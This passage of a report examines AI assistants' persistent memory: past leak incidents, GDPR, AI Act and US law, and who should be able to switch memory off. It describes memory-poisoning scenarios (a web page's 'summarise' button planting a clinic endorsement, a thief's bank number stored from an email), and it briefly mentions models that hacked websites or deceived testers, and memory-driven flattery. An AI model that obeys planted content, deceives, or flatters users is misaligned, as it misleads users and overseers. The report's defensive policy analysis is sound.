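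During an incident, the mode is a useful second barrier against theft, alongside a block on reads. Users can turn it off for a single chat, and it doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported in November 2026 that researchers had found a way around the mode and that OpenAI had fixed the flaw.

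### Has a provider ever switched memory off?

As of early December 2026, no status notice or news report appears to describe a provider disabling persistent memory to contain an incident. Providers may have done so without announcing it. The closest public cases involve related features.

In March 2023, before ChatGPT had persistent memory, some users saw the titles of other people's chats in their own history. The fault was in software that fetched data through shared connections. When someone cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply stayed in the connection and could go to the next person who used it. According to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, a server change at 1 a.m. on March 20 caused a surge in cancelled requests. The same fault may have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window.

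During a 2023 incident, OpenAI took all of ChatGPT offline. *ChatGPT Web Interface Incident* (2023), OpenAI's status page from that day, shows service restored about four and a half hours after the first notice, with conversation history still unavailable. OpenAI eventually restored everything except a few hours of history. The status page calls this a "loss of conversation history", so OpenAI may have spent part of the delay repairing damage, although people often describe it as a deliberate withdrawal of chat history.

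The company's response still follows much of the sequence for a memory incident. The company first stopped the exposure, then fixed the fault, searched its logs and combined several sources of data to identify and notify the people affected. It also added checks that returned data belongs to the user who requested it. Deleting everyone's history would have achieved little, because the faulty connections would have kept mixing up whatever users wrote next.

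In more recent cases, providers have also disabled the feature that caused the problem. Washenko (2026) reported in *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed* that Meta suspended chat sharing in its Muse assistant in October 2026 after researchers accessed 6,800 shared conversations, including internal company documents. In February, Anthropic disabled conversation compaction on Claude's website for about five hours, according to IsDown's *Outage in Claude* (2026). Compaction condenses a long chat to fit the context window. It works within one conversation, so it isn't persistent memory.

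The best public evidence on restoring memory comes from an accident in which some ChatGPT users' memories disappeared. IsDown's *Outage in OpenAI* (2025) dates the incident to 6 November 2025. OpenAI first recovered part of the missing data, but warned that people who had created memories during the incident might still see gaps. It continued to investigate those entries separately before reporting a full recovery. A provider that rolled back a poisoned store would face the same difficulty, because users would have continued to give the assistant information after the snapshot.

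## What does the law require of providers that store memories?

A provider that wipes, restores or copies a memory store is handling information about people, which many countries already regulate. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers nearly everything a provider does with stored memories about a user. The EU's AI Act has so far added few requirements for ordinary assistants. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so Americans' rights depend on their state, whether a hospital or insurer is involved, and what the provider promised them.

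### Is an inferred memory personal data?

The GDPR applies to personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A note saved in someone's account qualifies. Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, point out that applications usually keep memories in searchable storage. Providers can therefore find and delete one person's entries far more easily than facts a model learned in training.

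A memory that the assistant inferred is also personal data, even if it is wrong. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about a trainee accountant's exam, the EU's Court of Justice held that personal data includes opinions and assessments, such as an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers. In the earlier example, a user booked counselling for her sister. If the assistant notes that the user attends counselling herself, the note is false but is still the user's personal data. If the note identifies the sister, the sister has rights over it too.

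The GDPR protects health data more strictly than other personal data, and the court reads that category broadly. In 2024, it held that the details customers enter when they order pharmacy-only medicines online are health data, even if the medicine needs no prescription and might be for someone else. By that reasoning, the pharmacy's email about lithium in the earlier example is already health data before an assistant writes "has bipolar disorder" in a profile.

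### Grounds for keeping a profile

Under the GDPR, a company needs a lawful basis for each use of personal data. Three of the six lawful bases could plausibly cover memory: the user's consent, the need to perform a contract with the user, and the company's legitimate interests.

The contract basis is strongest when a user types "remember I'm vegetarian", because she is asking for that service. It is weaker when a background process profiles her without being asked. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the Court of Justice held that the processing must be objectively indispensable to the contract, and it doubted that personalised content met this test for a social network. The same objection could be raised against memory in an assistant that works well with it turned off.

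*Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide from Spain's data protection agency (AEPD), sets out the three-part test that a provider must pass if it relies on legitimate interests. The provider must identify the interest clearly, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the user's own interests must not outweigh it.

For health data, none of these is enough without explicit consent or another narrow exception. Someone who mentions lithium while asking about a side effect hasn't clearly agreed to a lasting record of her illness. Claude's default, which leaves health out of memory unless the user opts in, is easier to defend than saving the diagnosis and waiting for her to object.

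The GDPR also bars companies from reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. This rule resembles contextual integrity, but providers can define the purpose themselves, and "personalising your experience" could describe almost anything. Using the lithium note to answer a question about painkillers fits the reason she gave it, but using it to choose her advertisements is much harder to justify.

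### What users can demand

| GDPR right | What a user can require | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Access (Article 15) | A copy of her personal data, including inferences, and any available information about its source | The copy must not harm other people's rights |
| Correction (Article 16) | Changes to inaccurate data | An accurate record of an old opinion may need only a date or context |
| Erasure (Article 17) | Deletion once the provider has no grounds to keep the data | Exceptions cover some legal duties and legal claims |
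| Restriction (Article 18) | A freeze on use while the provider checks a disputed fact | The provider may keep storing the data |
| Portability (Article 20) | Data she provided, in a machine-readable format | Applies only where the basis is consent or contract |
| Objection (Article 21) | An end to processing based on legitimate interests | The provider can continue if it shows compelling grounds |

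Providers normally have one month to respond to an access request. ChatGPT's memory summary leaves out some of what ChatGPT may use, so sending a user that page alone wouldn't satisfy the request.

Correction matters because a memory system can save a misunderstanding. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks where to buy a sponge cake for a friend, and the system wrongly infers that she no longer has the allergy. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, so she can require the provider to correct the memory. She can also require the provider to stop using it while checking whether it is accurate, which is the legal equivalent of stopping reads for a single memory.

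The right to data portability is less helpful because it covers only data the person provided. Under European regulators' guidelines, that includes what she typed and what the service observed her doing, but not what the company inferred from it. A user who moves from ChatGPT to Claude could therefore demand her chats in a usable form, but might not get the profile ChatGPT built from them.

Memory synthesis also looks like profiling, which the GDPR defines as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person such as health, preferences or behaviour. Profiling is lawful with a proper basis, but Article 22 sets stricter rules for decisions that are made by automated means alone and have legal or similarly significant effects. The AEPD gives the example of an agent that sends employees news of events matching their declared interests, which doesn't reach that threshold. Article 22 would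 apply if an agent that remembered an applicant's illness refused her a loan with no human involved.

### Does erasing the summary suffice?

The answer depends on what the user asked for. Suppose the woman who takes lithium asks OpenAI to delete its profile of her but wants to keep her old chats. OpenAI can keep the chats because they serve a separate purpose, as a record she can reread. But if a background process rereads them and rebuilds the profile, OpenAI hasn't really carried out her request.

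If she asks OpenAI to erase the fact that she takes lithium, the right covers every copy OpenAI controls, including chats, saved memories and library files, unless OpenAI has a lawful reason to keep one. Erasing the summary alone would therefore not fulfil her request. This reading rests on the general wording of Article 17, because no court appears to have applied the article to a synthesised profile.

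To keep a deleted fact from returning, a provider may need to store a note of what its software must not infer, and that note can reveal the fact. Similarly, Gemini kept a record that a user had changed something about cats. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* adds that once software has stored personal information as embeddings, the numerical form it uses for searching, the information can end up in parts of a system where it is difficult to delete. The GDPR has no exception for providers whose product design makes deletion difficult.

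### Telling users about an incident

Under the GDPR, a personal data breach is a breach of security that leads to the loss, alteration, destruction or disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. A fault that shows one user's memories to another clearly meets this definition. A planted memory probably does too, because an outsider has altered the data stored about the user. A memory that only reinforces a user's delusion involves no breach of security, so the GDPR's rules on breaches don't apply.

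The company in control of the data must notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people affected without undue delay. For a personal account, that company is normally the provider. When a firm supplies its staff with an assistant, the firm is usually in control of the data, and the provider must alert the firm to the breach.

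In the case of the bookkeeper whose assistant stored a thief's account number, the firm might have no duty under the GDPR to notify anyone, because a limited company's bank details generally aren't personal data. If the supplier were a self-employed printer, the same false entry would be about a person and the duty could apply.

California's breach law is narrower. It covers the unauthorised acquisition of listed kinds of information, such as medical details linked to a name. A stranger who plants a false memory without taking any data would probably not trigger it.

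### Regulators' guidance on agents

The AEPD's February 2026 guide covers memory in more detail than any other regulator's document discussed here, although it addresses organisations that use agents and excludes private household use. It recommends separating memories by purpose, case and user, setting a retention period for each category of data, and removing harmful or outdated entries. It also suggests that organisations let users switch off persistent memory, even if only for risky parts of a task.

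The AEPD distinguishes between switching storage off and prompting an agent to ignore what it has stored. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" is closer to the second, because the source remains. An organisation that offered only that control would struggle to show that it had minimised the data it keeps.

One of the guide's examples is a customer service agent that saves a resolved complaint to handle later ones better. The agent may need to remember that a refund fixed a delivery problem, but the AEPD asks whether it also needs the customer's personal data. The same question applies to activity logs, which the agency calls a "shadow memory". Logs let investigators reconstruct an attack, but they can also retain deleted facts and a detailed record of what employees asked. The AEPD proposes recording little or no content in shared components, such as the language model, and keeping fuller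 logs separately for each purpose.

In the UK, where data protection law still closely resembles the GDPR, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published its *Tech futures* report on agents in January 2026. It warns of organisations that set overly broad purposes for processing data, agents that unintentionally infer sensitive facts, and personal assistants that concentrate a person's information in one place. According to Slaughter and May's *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications*, the report also identifies a new security risk, in which attackers insert false information into an agent's memory.

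The report isn't formal guidance, as Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes. In May, the ICO (2026) promised dedicated guidance on agents and a code of practice on AI in its work for 2026/27. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, is also preparing guidelines with the European Commission on how data protection law fits with the AI Act. The EDPB promised these for 2026 in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

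### What the EU AI Act adds

The AI Act covers American providers that sell in the EU, but most of its demanding duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for choosing job applicants, marking students and assessing credit. Remembering its user doesn't make a general assistant high-risk.

A workplace assistant could count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, which lists systems that allocate tasks according to workers' behaviour or personal traits. For example, an employer might have an assistant assign shifts based on what it remembers about who complained, who was ill and who copes well under pressure. An employer that puts a general product to this use could take on the legal duties of a provider. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose little risk, but not those that profile people.

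| Duty for high-risk systems | Who must act | What it could mean for memory |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Provider, by design | A person can interrupt the system and bring it to a safe halt, arguably including background writing |
| Corrective action (Article 20) | Provider | Fix, disable, withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules |
| Suspension of use (Article 26) | Organisation using the system | Stop using it on finding reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, and alert the provider and the authorities |
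| Serious incidents (Article 73) | Provider | Report within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and the most widespread harm |

Serious incidents include death, serious harm to health, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A mass leak of workers' illnesses from an assistant's memory could count as such a breach. None of the four articles mentions memory, and Article 26 requires an organisation to suspend the whole system. Turning off only the memory might remove the danger, but the employer would have to show that it did.

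These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

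Some of the Act's rules already apply to ordinary assistants. Since February 2025, the Act has banned systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. An assistant that used its memory of a person's disability to keep them talking might break this rule, though a regulator would have to prove both the distortion and the likely harm. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the Act's general start date remained 2 August 2026. Assistants must now make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI.

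Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models also have to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. This duty applies to the model, so a company could argue that it had nothing to report if the fault lay in the database around the model, as it did in most of the memory incidents described earlier.

### American consumer protection law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it matters to consumers and is likely to mislead a reasonable one. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. The legal risk of storing memories therefore depends largely on what the provider told its users. A company that promises to delete data but keeps it takes a greater risk than one that openly keeps everything.

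In a 2021 case, the FTC alleged that Everalbum, a photo storage company, had promised to delete the pictures of users who deactivated their accounts but kept them. The settlement required the company to delete both the photos and the facial recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. The FTC could seek a similar order against a provider that deleted chats but kept the profiles it had drawn from them.

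On 14 October 2026, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. The subpoenas seek documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News). Twelve days later, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic has told investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

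The investigation followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, and nothing public suggests that memory prompted it. But documents on privacy policies and marketing could include what the companies told users about memory and deletion. The subpoenas gather evidence and don't establish that either company broke the law.

States can bring their own cases. On the same day as the subpoenas, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading users, including children, about ChatGPT's safety. The states coordinated their complaints but filed them separately, and the complaints share large identical passages, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

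### State laws on privacy and companion chatbots

California's Consumer Privacy Act gives residents rights to see, correct and delete personal information that larger businesses hold. It expressly covers inferences that a business uses to profile someone, so a Californian can ask to see what an assistant has concluded about her. The right to delete is narrower, because it applies to information the business collected "from" the consumer. A provider could argue that it must delete her remark about sleeping badly but may keep its own conclusion that she is depressed, though that argument wouldn't work under the GDPR.

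California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across multiple interactions, with exceptions for customer service bots and some other tools. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a published procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. Every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

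New York's law, in force since November 2025, refers to memory more directly. Its definition of an AI companion includes retaining information from earlier sessions to personalise the interaction, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Operators must detect and respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and regularly remind users that the companion isn't human.

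Memory can thus help bring a chatbot under these laws, but neither law limits what the chatbot may remember or gives the user a way to erase what it remembers. It is also debatable whether they cover ChatGPT, which many people use for spreadsheets and some use as a confidant. Zweifel-Keegan finds that dozens of newer state and federal bills also deal with chatbot safety, but few deal with privacy.

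### Health information and OpenAI's exclusion

The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, protects medical information when doctors, hospitals, insurers or their contractors hold it. It generally doesn't cover what a person types into her own ChatGPT account. HIPAA can therefore protect a lithium prescription in her clinic's records but not the same information in her assistant's memory.

A clinic that wants a software company to handle patient information must first sign a business associate agreement, a contract that binds the company to HIPAA's safeguards. OpenAI excludes improved memory, its name for the continually updated summary, from these agreements. The feature is off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and in regulated Enterprise workspaces. Administrators can make it available to staff, but OpenAI instructs customers not to enter protected health information when using it, even if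 memory is limited to a single project.

A nurse therefore can't rely on improved memory to carry details of a patient's wound care from one shift to the next, although memory is well suited to this task. OpenAI doesn't explain the exclusion. One possible reason is that HIPAA generally requires a contractor to return or destroy patient information when the contract ends, where feasible, and this is hard when a profile blends many conversations.

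Some states fill part of the gap for consumers. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers health facts that a company infers from other information, including by machine learning. Companies need consent to collect more health data than a requested service requires, and people can have the data deleted. A user in Washington may therefore have stronger rights over a diagnosis stored by an assistant than a user in Idaho.

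### When a court orders a provider to keep deleted chats

A user's right to delete data can conflict with a litigant's right to evidence. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted to use ChatGPT's output logs to show how often it reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all the output logs it would otherwise delete. The order applied to future deletions, including those requested by users, until the court decided otherwise.

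The judge was concerned that deleted chats might contain a disproportionate share of the evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). As an invented example, suppose users delete 20% of chats, and articles appear in 5% of the deleted chats but only 1% of the rest. The rate across all chats would be 1.8%, but anyone studying only the surviving chats would find 1%.

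The order, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), recounts an earlier hearing at which Wang asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats of users who had requested deletion. OpenAI opposed what it called a "carte blanche, preserve everything request", citing its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. Days after the order, the court refused to reconsider or narrow it, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

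OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted data ended by agreement as of 26 September, under the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated 9 October. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and to continue preserving the outputs of certain agreed accounts. On 22 October, OpenAI added to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that the newspaper was still demanding it keep a set of user data from April to September.

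So if a user in Ohio deleted a chat about her divorce in June 2025, OpenAI might have kept it in a separate legal archive, while a chat she deleted in October would have followed OpenAI's normal deletion schedule. For a user in France, the agreement lifted the duty to keep the June chat too. The GDPR may help explain the difference. Under the GDPR, a legal duty to keep data overrides an erasure request only if it comes from EU law or a member state's law, so an American court order isn't enough by itself. The GDPR has a separate exception for legal claims, but it would be hard to stretch that to cover everyone's deleted chats.

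The order concerned output logs and didn't mention saved memories, which OpenAI stores separately. But a reply that repeated a memory would be an output, so a fact could survive in the preserved logs after the user had deleted both the memory and the chat. OpenAI could preserve that fact without letting ChatGPT use it again, much as a company quarantines data during an incident. An American company that expects a lawsuit over an incident must also take reasonable steps to preserve relevant evidence, so wiping a poisoned memory store could expose it to court sanctions.

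### Gaps in the law

No law in the EU, the UK or the United States appears to require a provider to record why its assistant saved a memory or what it later derived from it. Incident responders need this record to trace a poisoned memory. The GDPR entitles users to any available information about where their data came from, but a provider whose software kept none may have little to give them. General duties on security and accountability might imply that a provider should keep such a record, but nobody has established that they do.

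The law also barely regulates how an accurate memory changes an answer. An assistant could lawfully hold an accurate note of a user's opinion, show it to her on request, and still flatter her because of it. Data protection law covers the note, and consumer law might cover a false claim that the assistant is impartial. No rule requires the provider to test whether memory makes the assistant's answers worse, or to offer the user an answer to the same question produced without memory.

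Even defining what a memory law should cover is hard. Zweifel-Keegan points out that a rule about "inputs" and "outputs" could miss the hidden steps in between, where the software retrieves facts about the user and gives them to the model. A log of those steps may contain more about the user than the visible conversation does.

Other people in a user's life have rights they can rarely exercise. The sister in the counselling example doesn't know the memory exists, so she can't ask to see it. If she did ask, the provider would have to search the user's private profile, decide which sister the profile referred to, and answer without revealing anything about the user.

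The law is equally unclear about what happens to memories after a user dies. The GDPR doesn't protect dead people's data, although member states may make their own rules. *When your AI knows you better than anyone*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, notes that who inherits a person's AI "memories" depends on the provider's terms and local inheritance law. A daughter who gets access to her father's account might find his old chats, along with a profile of his fears and illnesses that he may never have read.

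## Who should have the power to restrict memory?

Data protection law gives people rights over what an assistant remembers about them, but it seldom settles who may switch memory off when something goes wrong. Users, parents, workspace administrators, providers, courts and regulators each hold part of that power today. Some can switch memory off without deleting what is stored, some delete the stored memories by switching it off, and some can read them.

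Three hypothetical cases help to test who should have the power to restrict memory. In the first, a "summarise" button on a popular health site plants a note in the assistant's memory, across 40,000 accounts, saying that the user trusts a particular private clinic. In the second, a fault shows some users the memories stored for strangers. In the third, the man from an earlier section who suspects that his neighbours are signalling to each other with their window blinds wants his assistant's memory left on because it contains his log. He is 34 and lives alone.

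### Who can restrict it now

Users have the switches and delete buttons described earlier, and a parent can control one of the switches for a teenager. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's can switch off "Reference saved memories", and the teenager can't switch it back on while the accounts remain linked. The setting is on by default except in some regions. Switching it off stops ChatGPT from using saved memories but doesn't delete them, whereas a parent who switches off ChatGPT's Health feature also deletes the teenager's synced health data.

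Either the parent or the teenager can end the link at any time. If the teenager ends it, OpenAI tells the parent, who can no longer manage any settings. The parent's control also ends when OpenAI identifies the account holder as 18 or older. Other settings don't change automatically at that point, so if a parent has switched memory off, it presumably stays off until the account holder turns it on.

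At work, an administrator's off switch overrides every employee's own setting. What then happens to the stored memories depends on the product.

| Product | Stored memories after the switch | What staff can then do | Can the employer read them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Business | Saved memories deleted | Start again if the owner turns memory back on | Not specified |
| Claude for organisations | Kept | Neither view nor delete them | Not individually, but data exports include them |
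| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Saved memories kept; details from chat history deleted after 30 days | Not turn memory back on themselves | Yes, with search tools |

As late as August 2026, Anthropic warned owners that turning off Claude's memory would permanently delete everyone's memories. An owner who did this to contain a poisoning incident would have destroyed the evidence along with every true memory in the firm. According to OpenAI, the owner of a ChatGPT Business workspace can still delete saved memories this way. Turning off Claude's memory no longer deletes everyone's memories, but an employee who wants to delete a memory of her interview with a competitor can't do so until the owner turns memory back on.

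ChatGPT Enterprise lets administrators set memory separately for each role, according to OpenAI's *Managing workspace settings in ChatGPT Enterprise*. In regulated workspaces, improved memory is off by default, and an administrator must turn it on before anyone can use it.

A provider can stop memory reads or writes for every account at once without asking anyone, because it runs the software. In the EU, a data protection authority can order a company to limit or stop a particular use of personal data, temporarily or permanently. The best-known court order about ChatGPT's stored data, issued in 2025, instead stopped OpenAI from deleting it.

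### What users can and can't judge

Often only the user can tell whether a memory is true. If a woman books counselling for her sister and the assistant records that she herself "attends counselling on Tuesdays", she knows this is wrong, but neither her provider nor a regulator could find that out without asking her. She would also suffer most if it reached her employer. For a personal account in ordinary circumstances, the user therefore seems to have the strongest claim to stop the assistant from saving memories, and to read and delete them.

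That claim is weaker in an incident, because she may not be able to tell that one is happening. None of the 40,000 people with the clinic note in memory knows that the others have it too, and the note looks like something any of them might have said. A label reading "saved from a web page" would help. But if half of them saw the label and deleted the note, the other 20,000 would still get advice that favours the clinic.

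Control over her own settings helps her even less with the leak, because the fault is in software she can't access. She can stop adding to what the leak might expose, but first someone has to tell her about it. The man with the log already has full control and is using it to keep memory on.

User control is therefore a good rule for everyday use, but it is not enough in an emergency. Providers can help without taking anything away from users. A provider could stop everyone's assistant from using the clinic note, show each user the note and its source, and let them decide whether to keep it, since some may really like the clinic.

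### Parents and teenagers

A parent may notice that a 15-year-old is being drawn into something harmful long before the teenager does. OpenAI lets parents switch off the assistant's memory on a teenager's linked account, but its design limits how much they can misuse this power because linking accounts doesn't let them read conversations. A father can switch off memory without learning that his son has asked the assistant about being gay.

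The teenager can unlink the accounts, so the control fails when the two disagree, but the parent is told and can start a conversation. A link that the teenager couldn't break would give the parent more control over that account, but many teenagers would open another one without the parent knowing.

Parents can do little about the clinic note or the leak except switch memory off after reading about such problems in the news. If the man with the log were 16, his mother could stop ChatGPT from using the saved note about the blinds, but she would probably have to notice the problem herself. OpenAI's safety notifications to parents cover serious self-harm concerns, signs of eating disorders, and accounts closed over conversations about violence, but not a fixed belief about the neighbours.

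For adults, OpenAI offers only an optional feature called Trusted Contact. The user chooses one person, whom OpenAI may notify about a serious concern involving suicide. OpenAI describes no way for that person to change the user's settings.

### Employers

An employer is responsible for the client files and payment details that pass through its staff's assistants. It is also well placed to respond when a hostile email reaches forty employees, because its security team can see all forty inboxes and switch memory off in one step. If the decision were left to each employee, the company would have to wait for the last one to act.

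But the tools that let an employer investigate memory also let it watch its staff. According to Microsoft, administrators can search, export and delete employees' Copilot memories, including details that Copilot inferred from old chats. An administrator looking for a false bank account number could come across a note that an employee "attends counselling on Tuesdays". As of May 2026, administrators couldn't stop Copilot from saving particular kinds of information, such as diagnoses, without turning memory off.

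Employees can't always protect themselves by deleting their conversations. Administrators of Gemini for organisations can decide whether staff may delete conversations or use temporary chats, according to Google Workspace's *Control whether your users can have temporary chats and delete conversations* (2026). Some organisations have good reasons to forbid deletion, such as a bank's duty to keep records, but an employee who mentions an illness in a work account may then have no way to remove it.

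The usual defence, that people should keep private matters out of a work account, is sensible advice, but memory makes it harder to follow because an assistant that schedules someone's week will learn about her hospital appointments. It would be better to separate the power to stop memory from the power to read it. Anthropic partly does this by preventing owners from opening individual memories, but anyone who can export the organisation's data can read them in the export.

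The conflict will probably worsen. Microsoft (2026) is developing a feature that keeps old versions of Copilot memories for security and compliance investigations. It would let an investigator see what a poisoned memory said before someone changed it, but it would also let a manager with the right permissions see what an employee had removed.

An employer could handle a case like the clinic note well among its own staff, and could turn memory off if it heard about a leak. But it shouldn't decide whether to restrict memory for the man with the log. To know that he was having delusions, it would have to monitor his conversations for signs of mental illness, and he would have good reason to fear for his job.

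### Providers

Speed matters most in the first two cases, and nobody can act faster than the provider. If 5% of the 40,000 people with the clinic note asked a medical question each day, and a fifth of those conversations produced bad advice, there would be 400 bad answers a day. Stopping the assistant from using the note after three hours would limit the total to about 50. The provider is also the only party that can search every account for the note or repair the fault behind a leak.

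Providers also have a commercial reason to keep memory running. *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), a report from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI on a workshop about portable memory, argues that lasting commercial advantage increasingly comes from understanding individuals over time. A user whose assistant has stored three years of details about her life is less likely to leave. When engineers find a possible fault, the company has to decide whether to switch memory off. Leaving it on could harm some users, but switching it off would annoy all of them and remind them how much the company stores.

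Someone at the provider would also have to decide which memories are bad. Deleting a thief's bank account number is easy to justify, but deleting a planted preference for a clinic is harder because some users may really prefer that clinic. A provider that sells advertising could also have its own interest in which businesses its assistant recommends.

A provider should still be able to stop a leak without waiting for permission. For these reasons, though, it should have to explain its decision afterwards, and somebody else should be able to order a stop if the provider refuses. The provider should also have more freedom to stop memory than to delete it, because users can recover from a mistaken stop within hours but may never recover from a mistaken deletion.

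### Regulators and courts

A regulator can force a company to act. It has no product to sell, must follow published rules, and can have its decisions overturned in court. Its weakness is that it acts slowly. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, citing the ChatGPT fault that exposed chat titles, among other concerns. The order came ten days after the fault, when OpenAI had already fixed it.

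At that speed, the clinic note would have produced about 4,000 bad answers before the order arrived. The Italian order was also very broad in practice, because OpenAI responded by withdrawing ChatGPT from the country entirely until 28 April. European law allows narrower orders. A data protection authority could, for example, tell a provider to stop background synthesis and leave everything else running.

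Even a slow regulator can be useful, because it does not need to act first. It can review what the provider did, extend a stop that the provider wants to end too soon, or end one that has gone on too long.

Courts can act quickly when they already have a case open. The 2025 order to preserve ChatGPT's output logs took effect at once for users around the world, which shows that a court can require a company to keep one category of data across a whole service. But hardly any of those users were involved in the lawsuit, and judges hear mainly from the parties, so a court can easily issue such an order without hearing from the people the data describes.

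Regulators and judges in commercial lawsuits would not normally handle the case of the man with the log. In many countries, a court can appoint a guardian for an adult who can no longer make decisions. That is too drastic a way to change a chatbot setting, because the process can take weeks and may also remove the person's control over money and medical care.

### Memory that users hold themselves

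All these arrangements leave the memory store with the provider. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *Building Trustworthy AI Agents*, argues for separating personal data stores from the AI systems that use them. A company that is good at building models isn't necessarily good at protecting data, and with separate stores, security can improve without waiting for the next model.

Schneier's main concern is integrity, which means keeping data correct and free from tampering. He thinks the industry has learned to keep data available and is working on keeping it secret, but has never properly solved integrity. The store he describes would gather data from many sources and serve many different models. It could prove to a bank that its contents were accurate, and its owner could grant or withdraw access and see who had looked. It would resist attempts to change the data ("write attacks")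 as well as attempts to read it, and people without security training could use it. Schneier has a stake in the idea, since he works on such a system at the company Inrupt.

The Human Context Protocol is a more detailed design for the same thing, and the Stanford workshop met in March 2026 to develop it. The Gates Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation and Amazon's cloud division helped organise the workshop. Under the protocol, an assistant that needs information about its user sends a request to a software layer between it and the memory store. One component checks what the user has allowed this assistant to see. Another selects the few items the task requires and removes unrelated details. A log that nobody can rewrite records every access and change. The design also keeps what the user said separate from what a model inferred, and gives each entry a source, a date and a level of confidence.

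For the woman who takes lithium, this could work much better than today's controls. She could let the assistant that writes her work emails see her calendar and job, and let only her health assistant see her medicines. The email assistant couldn't mention lithium to her manager because it would never receive that information. If she stopped trusting it, she could withdraw its access without affecting the others. But withdrawing access wouldn't remove what the assistant had already copied into its chats, and the workshop didn't settle how a withdrawal should spread through connected tools.

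Existing tools are much simpler. Anthropic offers an experimental feature for importing memories from other assistants into Claude and exporting Claude's own. When it moved users to Claude's new memory system this year, it told anyone who thought something was missing to export the old memory and paste the missing part into the new one.

Pasting memories from one assistant into another also transfers the bad ones. Suppose someone with the clinic note switches from ChatGPT to Claude and pastes in her memories. In ChatGPT, a record might still have shown that the note came from a web page. In Claude, the note arrives in her own message, as if she had vouched for it. A shared store would spread the note without any pasting, because every assistant she connected could read it. The Stanford report warns that inaccuracies could spread across systems in this way. It proposes attaching a source to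 every entry, which works only if every assistant records the source accurately and later assistants take it into account.

Losing central recall is a more serious objection. Today a provider could search its own systems for the clinic note and block all 40,000 copies. No company could do that if the copies were in 40,000 private stores, and the design is meant to keep those stores private. One remedy would be a public list of known bad memories, which each store downloads and checks against its own contents, much as antivirus software does. But the list would miss notes that an attacker had reworded, and whoever decided what goes on it would have much of the central power that the design was supposed to remove.

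User-held memory protects best against leaks between accounts, because a fault at one provider would expose only what that provider's assistant had received, not the user's whole history. The advantage shrinks if people pay a company to host their stores, because a fault at a large host could expose everything at once. Most people probably would pay for hosting. The Stanford report attributes the poor uptake of earlier systems partly to the trouble of running one's own storage.

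The design works worst for the man with the log. Schneier writes that an AI can't easily gaslight someone who controls "the authoritative record" of their own context. But this man's record is his log, which contains the claim that his neighbours are signalling to each other. If one assistant began to question that claim, he could connect the log to another that didn't.

This is mostly a choice for the future, since the Stanford report itself finds that the technology to make portability meaningful doesn't yet exist at scale. It would make sense to adopt the permissions, source labels and access log first, because providers could add all three to the memory stores they already run and still be able to remove a poisoned memory.

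### The AI Kill Switch Act

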